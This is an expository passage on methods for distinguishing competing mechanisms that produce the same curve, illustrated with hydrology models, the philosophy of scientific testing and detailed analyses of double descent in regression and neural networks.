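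Khatami, Peel and colleagues (2019), in *Equifinality and Flux Mapping*, measured how different the acceptable models can be. They used SIMHYD, a seven-parameter model that calculates a river's daily flow from rainfall and evaporation. Water in the model reaches the river by three routes: over the surface when rain falls faster than the soil can absorb it, through or over soil that is already wet, and slowly from groundwater. For each of 53 Australian catchments, they tried a million combinations of parameter values. They scored each run on a standard scale where 1 is a perfect match to the measured flow and 0 is no better than always guessing the average flow.

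At the Bremer River in Queensland, one model run scoring within 5% of the best sent almost 95% of the water through or over wet soil, while another drew almost 80% from groundwater. At Carmila Creek, even the 287 runs within 1% of the best score covered about a quarter of all the possible mixtures of the three routes. A planner who wanted to know how pumping groundwater would affect the creek could get very different predictions from models that match its flow almost equally well.

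But at Dombakup Brook in Western Australia, all 252 runs within 5% of the best had nearly the same mixture, mostly groundwater. So a matching curve narrows down the workings much more in some cases than in others. The score alone isn't enough to tell which case applies, because the best scores were similar, 0.78 at the Bremer River and 0.75 at Dombakup Brook. The Dombakup runs were also all versions of SIMHYD, and a model with different routes might match the brook as well.

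Measurements inside a system can distinguish between models that match its output about equally well. Khatami and colleagues describe a study in which Ebel and Loague ran one catchment model under five sets of starting and boundary conditions. All five runs matched the river's flow reasonably well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.82. Ebel and Loague then compared the predicted water pressure at three places with measurements, and four of the five runs did worse than a constant guess. The other had scored 0.76 on flow, so choosing the run with the best-matching flow curve would have meant choosing one that failed the pressure test.

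### Inference to the best explanation

Scientists still often and rightly infer causes from effects. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman named this reasoning "inference to the best explanation", in which we have a reason to believe a hypothesis if it explains the evidence better than any rival. A defender of toy models can accept all of these precedents and reply that a good toy model does more than produce a curve of roughly the right shape.

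This is a good reply when the toy model is simple, when its builders derived its predictions before seeing the target's curve, and when it matches several features at once. A model with nothing to adjust can't be tuned to fit, and builders who predict in advance can't pick a prediction because it succeeded. If the target shows three independent features, each with the same chances of 0.9 and 0.6 as the peak, the prior of 0.3 rises to 0.59, instead of 0.39 with the peak alone. Precise features help more, because a rival is less likely to give the right number by luck. The first descent, the peak and the second descent don't count as three independent features if anything that produces a peak also produces a descent on each side of it.

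Hodgkin and Huxley supported their equations for the nerve impulse in this way. They fitted the equations to recordings made at a steady voltage, then used them to calculate how fast a spike should travel along the axon. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. This result supported their account of the currents but not their picture of moving particles, because a successful prediction supports only the parts of a model that it depends on.

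The defence fails when nobody has listed the rival mechanisms. In the example of the peak, suppose the researcher can think of only one alternative to M, and that alternative would rarely produce a peak. The researcher then puts the chance of a peak without M at 0.05 instead of 0.6, which raises the probability of M from 0.39 to 0.89. The data are the same, so the extra confidence comes entirely from overlooking other mechanisms. A toy model's simplicity doesn't help, since an unlisted rival may be just as simple.

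The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Clauset and colleagues found two clear examples among their 24 data sets, the sizes of web downloads and the fortunes of the richest Americans. In both, a power law fitted better than every alternative they tried, but their test still ruled it out.

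## How to tell candidate mechanisms apart

When several mechanisms could produce the same curve, researchers can list the candidates, work out what else they would expect to observe under each one, and check the target model for something on which those expectations differ. Every kind of check can mislead, so the choice of check matters as much as the result.

### Where the rivals disagree

In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other sciences because their researchers routinely devised several hypotheses, designed an experiment that would rule out at least one of them whatever the outcome, and then repeated the process with the hypotheses that remained. Platt took the advice to start with several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had warned that scientists with a single theory grow fond of it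 and start forcing the facts to fit it. This warning is relevant to people who build toy models, since they usually start with a single theory.

One of Platt's examples comes from Francis Bacon, who wanted to know whether a body's weight is part of its own nature or comes from the Earth's attraction. Both ideas predict that a dropped stone will fall. But if weight comes from the Earth's attraction, and that attraction weakens with distance, things should weigh slightly less at the top of a tall steeple. Bacon proposed carrying up two clocks, one driven by weights and one by a spring. If the Earth's attraction causes weight, the weight-driven clock should fall behind the spring-driven one.

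The same reasoning works for learning curves. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, models a learner that meets one of $K$ situations at each step, with situation $k$ coming up with probability $p_k$. Suppose the learner masters each situation on first meeting it and never forgets. After $t$ steps, the chance that the next situation is one it hasn't mastered is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k (1-p_k)^t$$

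If a few situations are common and many are rare, this error can fall as a power law, because the learner keeps encountering rare situations for the first time. The error can also follow a power law in another version of the model, where all situations are equally common but the learner becomes less likely to master a new one as its overall level rises. With suitable settings, the error in both versions eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

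Presenting every situation equally often could distinguish the two explanations. If rare situations caused the power law, the error should now decay exponentially, as $(1-1/K)^t$. If growing difficulty caused it, the power law should remain. The test is easy with flash cards but much harder with a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the situations a language model has to master.

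Platt also suggested asking of any theory, "what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" Comparing a toy model with the target's curve is a poor test of the hypothesis if the builder adjusted the model to match that curve.

### Tests that a false hypothesis would fail

In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) say that a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. In their example, a student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that the student has mastered the material if hardly anyone who hadn't mastered it could have scored so high.

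In the earlier invented example, a large network had a 60% chance of showing a double descent peak even without the toy model's mechanism, so a false hypothesis would usually pass a test that looked for the peak. The other observation was a severe test because it had only a 5% chance of occurring without the mechanism.

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, criticizes a common method that compares two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite factor, but it barely counts against "30% of swans are white". Similarly, a toy model can explain the data better than one weak rival without having passed a demanding test. The ratio also doesn't account for how the researcher found the winner, so the best of 20 toy models gets the same ratio as it would if it were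 the only one tried. Mayo is criticizing this two-way comparison, not Bayesian reasoning in general.

No test is severe against every possible rival. For two centuries, Newton's theory of gravity passed tests that general relativity would also have passed. Those tests still strongly supported narrower claims, such as that the Sun's pull weakens with very nearly the square of the distance. Likewise, when researchers use a toy model to explain a ResNet, they can test the narrow claim "wrong labels cause most of this ResNet's peak" much more severely than the broad claim "this ResNet works like a linear regression".

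Another way to make a test harder is to require a candidate mechanism to reproduce several patterns at once. Volker Grimm and colleagues described this approach in 2005 as pattern-oriented modelling, mainly for ecologists who simulate individual animals or trees. Many models can reproduce any one pattern, but far fewer can reproduce several that concern different parts of the system. In 2002, for instance, Railsback and Harvey compared three rules for how trout choose where to live in a stream. They tested the rules against six known habits of real trout, and only one rule reproduced all six.

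When Gregor Mendel crossed hybrid pea plants with each other, about 9/16 of the offspring had round yellow peas, 3/16 round green, 3/16 wrinkled yellow and 1/16 wrinkled green. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares Mendel's mechanism, in which parents pass on separate factors for the two traits, with a rule that gives every pea a 3/4 chance of being round and an independent 3/4 chance of being yellow, whatever its parents were. Both produce the same fractions for this cross. But for a cross between a hybrid and a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's mechanism gives a quarter of each type, while the fixed rule still gives 9/16 round yellow, so the fixed rule can't match the results of both crosses.

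### Kinds of test

Five kinds of test are useful for toy models of deep learning. Model recovery, in the last row of the table, checks the researchers' analysis rather than the target itself.

| Test | What a good result can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence test | The feature moves with a setting as the candidate predicts | That no rival predicts the same movement |
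| Removal test | The feature needed something that the treatment took away | Which of the things taken away it needed |
| Internal-variable test | The predicted quantity exists in the target and changes at the right time | That the quantity causes the feature |
| Prediction with no fitted parameters | The candidate gives the right numbers without adjustment | Any part of the mechanism that the prediction doesn't use |
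| Curve collapse | A family of curves obeys one scaling rule | What produces the rule |
| Model recovery | The analysis can distinguish the listed candidates | That the true mechanism is on the list |

In a dependence test, such as presenting Novikov's situations equally often, researchers change one setting and track how the curve's feature moves. The test is most informative when one candidate predicts a movement and its rival predicts none, or a movement in the opposite direction. It misleads when changing the setting unintentionally changes something else. If researchers double the training set and keep the number of epochs the same, the network also takes twice as many gradient steps, and either change could move the peak. They can check by training another set of networks on the doubled data for the original number of steps.

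A removal test takes away the supposed cause and checks whether the feature disappears. Many of these tests can't isolate one cause because the treatment removes other possible causes too. Louis Pasteur faced this problem when studying why broth spoils in open flasks. Sealing a flask of boiled broth keeps it fresh, but it shuts out both air and the microbes carried by dust, so the result was also consistent with the view that air itself produced life in the broth. Pasteur used flasks with long S-shaped necks, which let in air but trapped the dust. The broth stayed fresh, so air itself was not the cause of the spoiling.

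A common intervention in deep learning is regularization, a group of methods that restrain a network, for example by penalizing large weights or stopping training early. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that researchers no longer expect double descent to appear with appropriate regularization. This doesn't favor the toy regression model's mechanism over others that act through large weights, because a penalty on large weights would shrink the peak under any of them. If the penalty has a 95% chance of flattening the peak under either of two mechanisms, seeing it flatten doesn't change their relative odds.

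A removal test is more specific when the treatment acts on only one candidate's cause. For example, correcting the wrong labels without changing the training method is more specific than penalizing all large weights. Researchers can also run a control that disturbs the network about as much but leaves the supposed cause in place, and they can restore the cause after removing it to see whether the feature returns. If the candidate predicts how much of the peak should remain when half of the cause is removed, they can test that too.

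Removing a proposed cause can be just as informative when the phenomenon persists. According to a popular theory, loss follows a power law because the data contains power laws. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences without any power laws and still found power-law scaling. Power laws in data are therefore not necessary for power-law scaling in general, though they might still contribute to it in models trained on ordinary text.

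An internal-variable test takes the quantity that drives the curve in the toy model and measures it in the target. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record everything inside a network, which makes such tests easy to run but also makes coincidences easy to find. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrated the problem with a deliberately absurd test. They rounded the parameters of networks from published examples and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance through both double descent and grokking. A large network has so many measurable quantities that some will rise or fall at the right moment without causing the phenomenon, either by chance or because training changes them too.

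The test is stronger if the toy model specifies the quantity before anyone measures it, and if the quantity changes before the curve does. The best follow-up is to change the quantity directly and see whether the curve responds. Confirmation in several settings also helps. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) gives induction heads as a successful example. These parts of a transformer find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Researchers first saw them form as the model got better at learning from examples in its prompt, and later work confirmed the link by several methods.

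Predicting with no fitted parameters prevents researchers from adjusting a toy model until it matches. They measure the toy's inputs in the target, such as the amount of label noise, and calculate the size of the feature. If they can't measure every input, they can estimate the others in one experiment and keep those values fixed in later ones. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) formalized this second approach in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. They estimate a model's parameters under one experimental design and test its predictions under a new one. This is a harder test than cross-validation, which uses fresh data from the same design.

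Two different mechanisms can predict the same number, even when that number is exactly right. Platt notes that Niels Bohr's and Erwin Schrödinger's theories of the atom give exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Yet electrons travel in definite orbits only in Bohr's theory. Platt thought that agreement to five decimal places excludes a great many alternatives but that agreement to one or two "may be a trap for the unwary". Most predictions about learning curves agree with measurements to only one or two decimal places.

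### When curves collapse

To test a theory by curve collapse, researchers take a family of curves, such as the loss curves of networks of different sizes, and rescale the axes of each by a factor that the theory predicts. If the theory is right about how the curves scale, they all fall on a single curve. Physicists often use this method to show that systems of different sizes obey the same rule.

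Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, each for roughly the compute-optimal length of time for its size. They subtracted the irreducible loss from each loss curve, then divided both the remaining loss and the compute by their values at the end of training. The resulting curves nearly coincided across model sizes. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the differences between sizes were smaller than the differences between random seeds for a single size.

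Qiu and colleagues also showed why this happens in the simpler case of a constant learning rate. Suppose the loss of a network with $p$ parameters after $t$ units of training data is the sum of two power laws and a floor:

$$L(t,p) = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$$

Compute is proportional to $t$ times $p$, so with a fixed budget, a bigger network has to train on less data. The loss is lowest where a small shift in either direction gains nothing, which happens when $\mu t^{-\mu} = \nu p^{-\nu}$. Training each network to that point keeps the two power laws in the same ratio, $r = \nu/\mu$, at every size. If $x$ is the fraction of training completed, the loss above the floor, divided by its final value, is

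$$\ell(x) = \frac{r\,x^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1}$$

The result does not depend on the number of parameters. For example, if $\mu$ and $\nu$ are both 0.5, a network of any size is about 21% above its final value halfway through training.

Any mechanism that gives a sum of two power laws will produce this collapse, so the collapse is a good test of the formula but a weak test of why the formula holds. Part of the agreement is automatic, because dividing each curve by its final value makes them all end at the same point. The rest is not automatic, since Qiu and colleagues broke the collapse in transformers trained on chess games by raising the exponent relating training data to model size from 1.02 to 1.2. Collapse would be weaker evidence if researchers had picked a separate factor for each curve by eye, because they would then have almost as many adjustments as curves.

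### Several causes, and causes that change with scale

These tests are simplest when the target's feature has one cause. In the earlier example of a network with a 10-point peak, two causes, A and B, could each contribute part of the peak, produce it only together, or each be enough to produce it alone. Removing A and B separately and then together can distinguish these cases. The table gives the height of the peak that would remain after each removal, in percentage points.

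| How the causes combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add, with 6 points from A and 4 from B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| The peak needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough alone | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The full set of experiments takes four groups of training runs, counting the untreated networks, and the number doubles with each further suspect.

Researchers can also miss a cause by testing for it at too fine a level of detail. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* describes research in which a network's high-level mechanisms were consistent while the particular neurons involved fluctuated considerably. If researchers disable the neurons that carried out one step of a mechanism earlier in training, and nothing happens, the mechanism may still be present because other neurons have taken over that step.

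Another difficulty is that the main cause of a behavior can differ between the toy's conditions and the target's, which is called a change of regime. A small steel ball sinking through honey and a hailstone falling through air both speed up until they reach a steady speed. The ball is slowed mainly by the honey's viscosity and the hailstone mainly by pushing air out of the way, so doubling the radius quadruples the ball's steady speed but raises the hailstone's by only about 40%. A physicist who used the ball as a toy model of hail would match the shape of the speed curve but choose the wrong kind of resistance.

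Researchers can look for a change of regime by changing the toy model into the target system in small steps and repeating a dependence test at each step. Barkeshli and colleagues did something similar in the other direction. They replaced natural text with text from simpler and simpler language models and found that the scaling exponent for model size changed steadily. But a steady change can still involve more than one mechanism. The relation between a falling ball's radius and its terminal speed also changes gradually between honey and air, as inertial drag takes over from viscous drag.

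### Checking the analysis on known answers

Many comparisons end with a statistical analysis that fits every candidate to the target's curve and selects the best. Model recovery checks whether the analysis can select correctly. Researchers simulate curves from each candidate, so they know which candidate generated each curve, and then fit all the candidates to every simulated curve. *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2004) proposes a version of this for two models. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) addresses comparisons among more than two. Schultheis and Naidu stress that such comparisons must account for model complexity, since a flexible model can fit curves generated by a rival.

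Consider a hypothetical case with two candidates, A and B. Researchers simulate 100 curves from each. A wins the fit on 90 of the curves made by A, which sounds reassuring, but also on 40 of the curves made by B. If A then wins on the target's curve, the odds in favour of A increase by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A made the curve})}{P(\text{A wins} \mid \text{B made the curve})} = \frac{0.90}{0.40} = 2.25$$

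From even odds, a win for A raises its probability only to about 69%. A win for B would be stronger evidence, even though the analysis correctly identifies B less often. B wins on 60 of its own curves and on 10 of A's, so a win would multiply its odds by six and raise its probability to about 86%.

This also happens with real models. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, simulated five models of how people choose between two slot machines. The simplest learned nothing and chose at random, with a fixed preference. The most complex learned from rewards and also tended to repeat its earlier choices. Model comparison always picked the simplest model for data that model had generated, but it picked the most complex model for only 30% of the data that one had generated. Yet if all five models were equally likely beforehand, the simplest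 had a 54% chance of having generated the data when it was picked, and the most complex had a 97% chance. The simplest model was sometimes picked for data from the learning models because their choices were so noisy that they looked random.

When Wilson and Collins reduced the noise in the simulations, the models became much easier to tell apart. Researchers therefore need to simulate candidates under conditions like the target's, ideally before paying for training runs. A method that separates two mechanisms on smooth curves with a thousand points may fail on eight language models with one training run each.

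Model recovery covers only the candidates on the list, and Wilson and Collins point out that infinitely many others exist. They recommend simulating the winning model to see whether it reproduces patterns that weren't used to fit it. In their example from Palminteri and colleagues, a simulated learner faced a task in which the good option sometimes became the bad one. A model that repeated past choices fitted the learner's behaviour better than a model that responded to the last reward. But the repeating model ignored rewards, so when the researchers ran it on its own, it couldn't switch to the new good option.

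A sound analysis can also lead to the wrong candidate. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* notes that a complex process can generate exactly the same data as a simple one, and that a good method will then select the simple one. This is sensible if the goal is an economical description of the data, but finding out which process operates in the target requires measuring something else.

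Researchers can similarly check methods that look inside networks by testing them on networks whose mechanisms are known. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes taking explicit programs and training transformers of different sizes, from two to six layers, to follow the same steps internally. The researchers therefore knew in advance which networks should count as alike. Nobody has this knowledge in advance for a large language model trained in the ordinary way, so a method that passes on the small networks could still fail on the large one.

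## Double descent: one shape, several causes

Double descent is the easiest of the five curves to test, because researchers can solve its simplest toy model completely. The solution gives the peak's height in terms of a few quantities that they can then measure in a network.

### The peak in linear regression

A regression has $N$ training examples with $D$ inputs each. The inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. The true answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each training label is the true answer plus random noise with variance $s$. The regression estimates the $D$ weights from these noisy labels.

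With more examples than inputs, only noise makes the estimated weights wrong. How far it shifts a weight depends on how much that weight's input varies independently of the other inputs in the training set. If the other inputs nearly predict it, the regression has little evidence for telling their effects apart, and a little noise can change the weight a lot. The variance of the estimated weight is $s/Q$, where $Q$ is the sum of squares, over the training examples, of the part of the input that the other inputs can't predict.

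Predicting one input from the other $D-1$ uses up $D-1$ degrees of freedom, so $Q$ behaves like a sum of $N-D+1$ squared normal values. The average of one divided by a sum of $k$ such squares is $1/(k-2)$. Each weight therefore has an average squared error of $s/(N-D-1)$. The inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, so on a new example the errors from the $D$ weights simply add up:

$$E_{\text{noise}} = \frac{sD}{N-D-1} \qquad \text{for } D < N-1$$

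With more inputs than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. The regression takes the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also the one that gradient descent reaches if every weight starts at zero. The calculation is then the same with examples and inputs swapped. What matters is how much each example differs from the other $N-1$, and the result is

$$E_{\text{noise}} = \frac{sN}{D-N-1} \qquad \text{for } D > N+1$$

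With 100 examples, the noise error changes with the number of inputs as follows.

| Inputs ($D$) | Noise error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0$s$ |
| 90 | 10$s$ |
| 98 | 98$s$ |
| 110 | 11$s$ |
| 200 | 1.0$s$ |

At 99, 100 and 101 inputs, the average is infinite.

Above the threshold there is also a second kind of error, the bias. The examples provide evidence about only $N$ of the $D$ directions in which inputs can vary, and the regression sets its weights along the others to zero. If $B$ is the sum of the squares of the true weights, this loses a fraction $1-N/D$ of it on average, so the total is

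$$E = B\left(1-\frac{N}{D}\right) + \frac{sN}{D-N-1}$$

The bias accounts for the first descent in Nakkiran's experiment, which held the number of inputs at 1,000 and added examples. With $B=1$ and $s=0.01$, the formulas give an error of 0.51 at 500 examples and 0.19 at 900. The error rises to 1.11 at 990 examples, then falls to 0.10 at 1,100. Without noise there would be no peak, because the bias falls steadily to zero.

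Real inputs are neither independent nor normal, but the tutorial from ICLR Blogposts shows that the prediction error still splits into one term per direction. A term is large when the training inputs barely vary along that direction, the labels contain something there that the model can't capture, and the test input varies a lot along it. Regressions on life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes showed a sharp peak at the threshold, and removing any one of the three conditions eliminated it. The part of the labels that the model can't capture may be random or may be a regular pattern that no weighted sum of the inputs can express.

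According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this model is valuable because it isolates one mechanism behind the peak. In neural networks, the peak has at least one other cause.

### Two peaks in one network

In linear regression, $D$ is both the number of inputs and the number of weights, but a network with 196 inputs can easily have tens of thousands of parameters. The regression therefore doesn't settle whether a network's peak should appear when the number of examples equals the number of inputs or the number of parameters, $P$.

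d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, found that it can appear at both. They started with a random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Each of its $P$ features is a random mixture of the inputs, passed through a simple nonlinear function known as the activation function. Only the weights on these features learn, so the model is a linear regression on $P$ features made from $D$ inputs, and its test error has an exact formula when all the numbers are large. They then trained three-layer networks with 196 inputs on artificial data, averaging over 10 random seeds.

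The random-feature model's error peaked only at $N=P$ when the label noise had half the variance of the signal, but a further peak appeared at $N=D$ when the noise had five times the signal's variance. The trained networks showed the same two peaks. d'Ascoli and colleagues named this triple descent, though they note that the error usually doesn't fall before the earlier peak.

They explained the two peaks by splitting the features into a linear part and a nonlinear part that behaves like random noise. The linear part has only $D$ independent directions, however many features there are. At $N=D$, some of these directions barely vary in the training set, as in ordinary regression, but the nonlinear part adds variation along them, which makes the peak modest instead of enormous. The same problem affects the full set of features only at $N=P$, where its smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and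 the error rises sharply.

They also found that label noise alone causes the peak at $N=D$, while the peak at $N=P$ comes from both label noise and the random starting weights, so a network can overfit even when every label is correct. As a result, the two peaks respond differently to almost everything researchers can change.

| Change | Peak at $N=D$ | Peak at $N=P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the label noise | Disappears | Survives |
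| Use a more nonlinear activation function | Shrinks | Grows |
| Average 10 models with different starting weights | Hardly changes | Shrinks |
| Penalize large weights | Hardly changes | Shrinks |
| Train for longer | Appears early and stays | Appears late |

Averaging models reduces the peak at $N=P$ because each model's random starting weights push its predictions in a different direction. The delay occurs because gradient descent needs time proportional to $1/\lambda$ to learn along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so errors along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues take the longest to develop.

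Regression on the raw inputs, used as a toy model of a network's peak at $N=P$, matches the peak's shape but fails two tests of what the peak depends on. It has no peak without noise, and averaging over starting weights doesn't change its peak because its solution doesn't depend on where training starts. Regression on random features passes both tests. At a more abstract level, both peaks share a mechanism, in which the model fits something unpredictable along directions that barely vary. They differ in which directions these are and what the model fits along them.

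On images of handwritten digits, the random-feature model had peaks at $N=D$ and $N=P$. But when d'Ascoli and colleagues trained full networks on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, they found a broad region of overfitting below $N=D$ instead of one clear peak. The other peak moved during training, and its position grew more slowly than the number of parameters. They attribute the broad region to the uneven way photographs vary, which can also give ordinary regression several peaks. The exact position of a peak is therefore a poor test on realistic data, though the direction in which it moves can still be informative. For example, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate data by removing noise step by step. It reports that the model size at the peak increases with the number of training examples, as it does in the random-feature model.

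### When the horizontal axis changes its meaning

One of Belkin and colleagues' double descent curves came from decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions until each reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. They plotted test error against the total number of leaves. They first added leaves to a single tree. Once it had fitted the training data and couldn't usefully grow further, they added leaves by growing more trees and averaging their predictions.

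The peak appears exactly where Belkin and colleagues switched from growing larger trees to adding more trees. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) repeated the experiment on 10,000 handwritten digits, varying the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. Error followed an ordinary U or L shape as they grew a fixed number of trees, and only fell as they added trees with a fixed number of leaves. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. They found the same with boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Belkin and colleagues had increased the number of rounds of correction until the model fitted its training data, and then averaged several such models.

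The second descent in these models comes from averaging, which cancels some of the individual trees' errors. Averaging would have helped smaller trees too, so the descent does not require any special behaviour at the interpolation threshold.

Random-feature regression is harder to analyse in this way because nobody visibly switches methods, but Curth and colleagues proved that a switch still happens. When there are more features than the $n$ training examples, the smallest-weights solution is equivalent to finding the $n$ main directions in which the features vary and running an ordinary regression on those. Past the threshold, the model stops fitting additional weights, and new features only improve the directions. When they fitted fewer than $n$ directions and then added features, the peak moved to the left. By alternating between adding directions and adding features, they could produce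 any number of peaks, including some beyond the threshold.

For trees, this mechanism differs from the one in the least-squares derivation, but for random-feature regression the two seem to be the same. Fitting fewer directions means dropping those with the least variance, and fitting noise along those directions produces the peak. If the noise explanation is right, the peak should also move.

Curth and colleagues also proposed replacing the raw parameter count with an effective one. All the models they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. If $w_i(x)$ is the weight on label $i$ when the model predicts the answer for input $x$, the effective number of parameters is

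$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)^2$$

A model that always predicts the average label has one effective parameter, and a model that copies the label of the nearest training example has $n$, one per training example. The number of effective parameters, measured on new inputs, stops growing past the interpolation threshold. The double descent curves become more traditional U shapes when test error is plotted against this number.

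Some of that folding is automatic. If the weights don't depend on the labels, label noise of variance $s$ gives each prediction a variance of $s\sum_i w_i(x)^2$, so the effective number of parameters on new inputs is the noise error multiplied by $n/s$. In the regression with 100 examples, it is about 102 at 50 inputs, 9,800 at 98 inputs and 101 at 200 inputs. Because this measure of complexity peaks wherever the noise error does, using it is bound to make the curve look more orderly. The measure describes how much noise reaches the predictions but doesn't explain why.

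A neural network's predictions are not a weighted sum of its training labels, so extending the measure to networks requires an approximation. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) treated each small training step as linear and added up the steps. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. The result passes the internal-variable test, but so would the result of any mechanism that lets less noise into the predictions of large networks. Widening a network is also not obviously equivalent to starting a second tree, so the evidence for a switch between two methods is much stronger for trees than for networks.

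### A peak from a change in what the model stores

Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic found a peak in a toy model that has no noisy labels. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), they trained a tiny network to compress 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct them. Each number, or feature, was zero 99.9% of the time. Because so few features are active at once, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

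With a few hundred training examples or fewer, the network stored the examples themselves, spacing them evenly around a circle. With many thousands, it stored five of the features as the corners of a pentagon and largely did not represent the rest. In between, neither pattern was clear, and test loss rose before falling again. The correct output was always identical to the input, so the labels contained no noise, and the unavoidable error came from compressing 10,000 numbers into two.

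In a comment alongside the paper, the researcher Adam Jermyn tested two explanations for when this toy model switches from storing examples to storing features. The first was that it switches when a penalty on large weights makes it impossible to store more examples. The second was that it has to see each feature several times first. Changing the penalty didn't move the switch, but changing how often features appeared did. The switch came when the network had seen each feature roughly 10 times, although the pattern was less clean in networks with more than two dimensions.

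Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn both reproduced the bump. Test losses in Jermyn's version reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original, and nobody could find the reason. Henighan and colleagues left open whether the mechanism operates in real networks. If it does, fixed-feature regression won't show it, because a model whose features never change can't switch from storing examples to storing features.

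### Double descent during training

Nakkiran and colleagues also found that a single network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during training. They proposed one explanation for both this pattern and the peak in test error as model size increases. They defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. This number grows with wider networks and longer training. They hypothesized that test error peaks whenever this number passes the size of the training set, whatever made it grow.

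The main rival explanation is that networks learn some useful features much more slowly than others. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, credit an early version to Heckel and Yilmaz (2020). Heckel and Yilmaz showed that in linear regression each feature has its own U-shaped error curve, and that curves with different timings can add up to two descents. They also removed the peak by giving each feature its own learning rate so that the curves lined up. This removal test was fairly specific because it changed the timing but not the data.

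The arithmetic is short. Suppose the true weight along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is 1, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. After $t$ steps, a fraction $a=(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ remains to be learned, and the error along that direction is

$$a^2 + \frac{s}{\lambda}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the error from signal the model hasn't learned yet, and the second is the error from noise it has learned. Suppose $s/\lambda$ is 0.5 for a fast direction. Its error starts at 1, falls to 0.33 and then rises to 0.5. If there is also a slow direction without noise, whose error falls from 1 to 0 later, the total error starts at 2, falls to 1.33, rises to 1.5 and finally falls to 0.5.

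Stephenson and Lee's model produces this shape by assuming that noise affects only the directions with large eigenvalues. When they spread the noise evenly, they found no double descent during training at any setting, so the result depends heavily on that assumption. They argue informally that randomly changed labels do affect directions unevenly. In *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021) use evenly spread noise and get the curve by making some inputs vary far more than others. Their model's error changes with training time and the penalty on large weights much as it does for a ResNet-18 with 15% label noise, though only the shape matches.

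Stephenson and Lee went further and tested predictions derived from their model. They trained ResNet18 at four widths on CIFAR-10, with up to 10% of the labels randomized and 10 random seeds for each combination.

| Prediction of the linear model | Result in ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| No peak below a certain level of label noise | No peak below 2.5% noise, a strong one above it in wide networks |
| With enough noise, stopping at the first low point beats training to the end | True at 10% noise |
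| Networks that are too small have no peak | Little or no peak at the two smallest widths |
| Networks that are large enough have no peak | Not observed |

The noise threshold distinguishes the two explanations because Stephenson and Lee read the complexity hypothesis as predicting a peak at every noise level. The data could still contain a smaller peak that is hard to see, since the bump at 2.5% noise was only about as large as the random jitter in the test error. Stephenson and Lee avoided the harder set of photographs with a hundred classes, on which Nakkiran and colleagues had seen a peak without adding noise, because many of its labels are wrong or ambiguous. So the earlier result isn't clear evidence of a peak without label noise either.

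The failed prediction is harder to judge because the widest network had only about twice as many parameters as a standard ResNet18, and Stephenson and Lee suggest that it may not have been wide enough. Linear models also predict that test error should eventually rise again as models grow, which Stephenson and Lee said nobody had seen in deep networks. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) reports such a "final ascent" in a transformer when noise was high relative to the amount of data, but not in its ResNets. The linear model may therefore describe some network architectures better than others.

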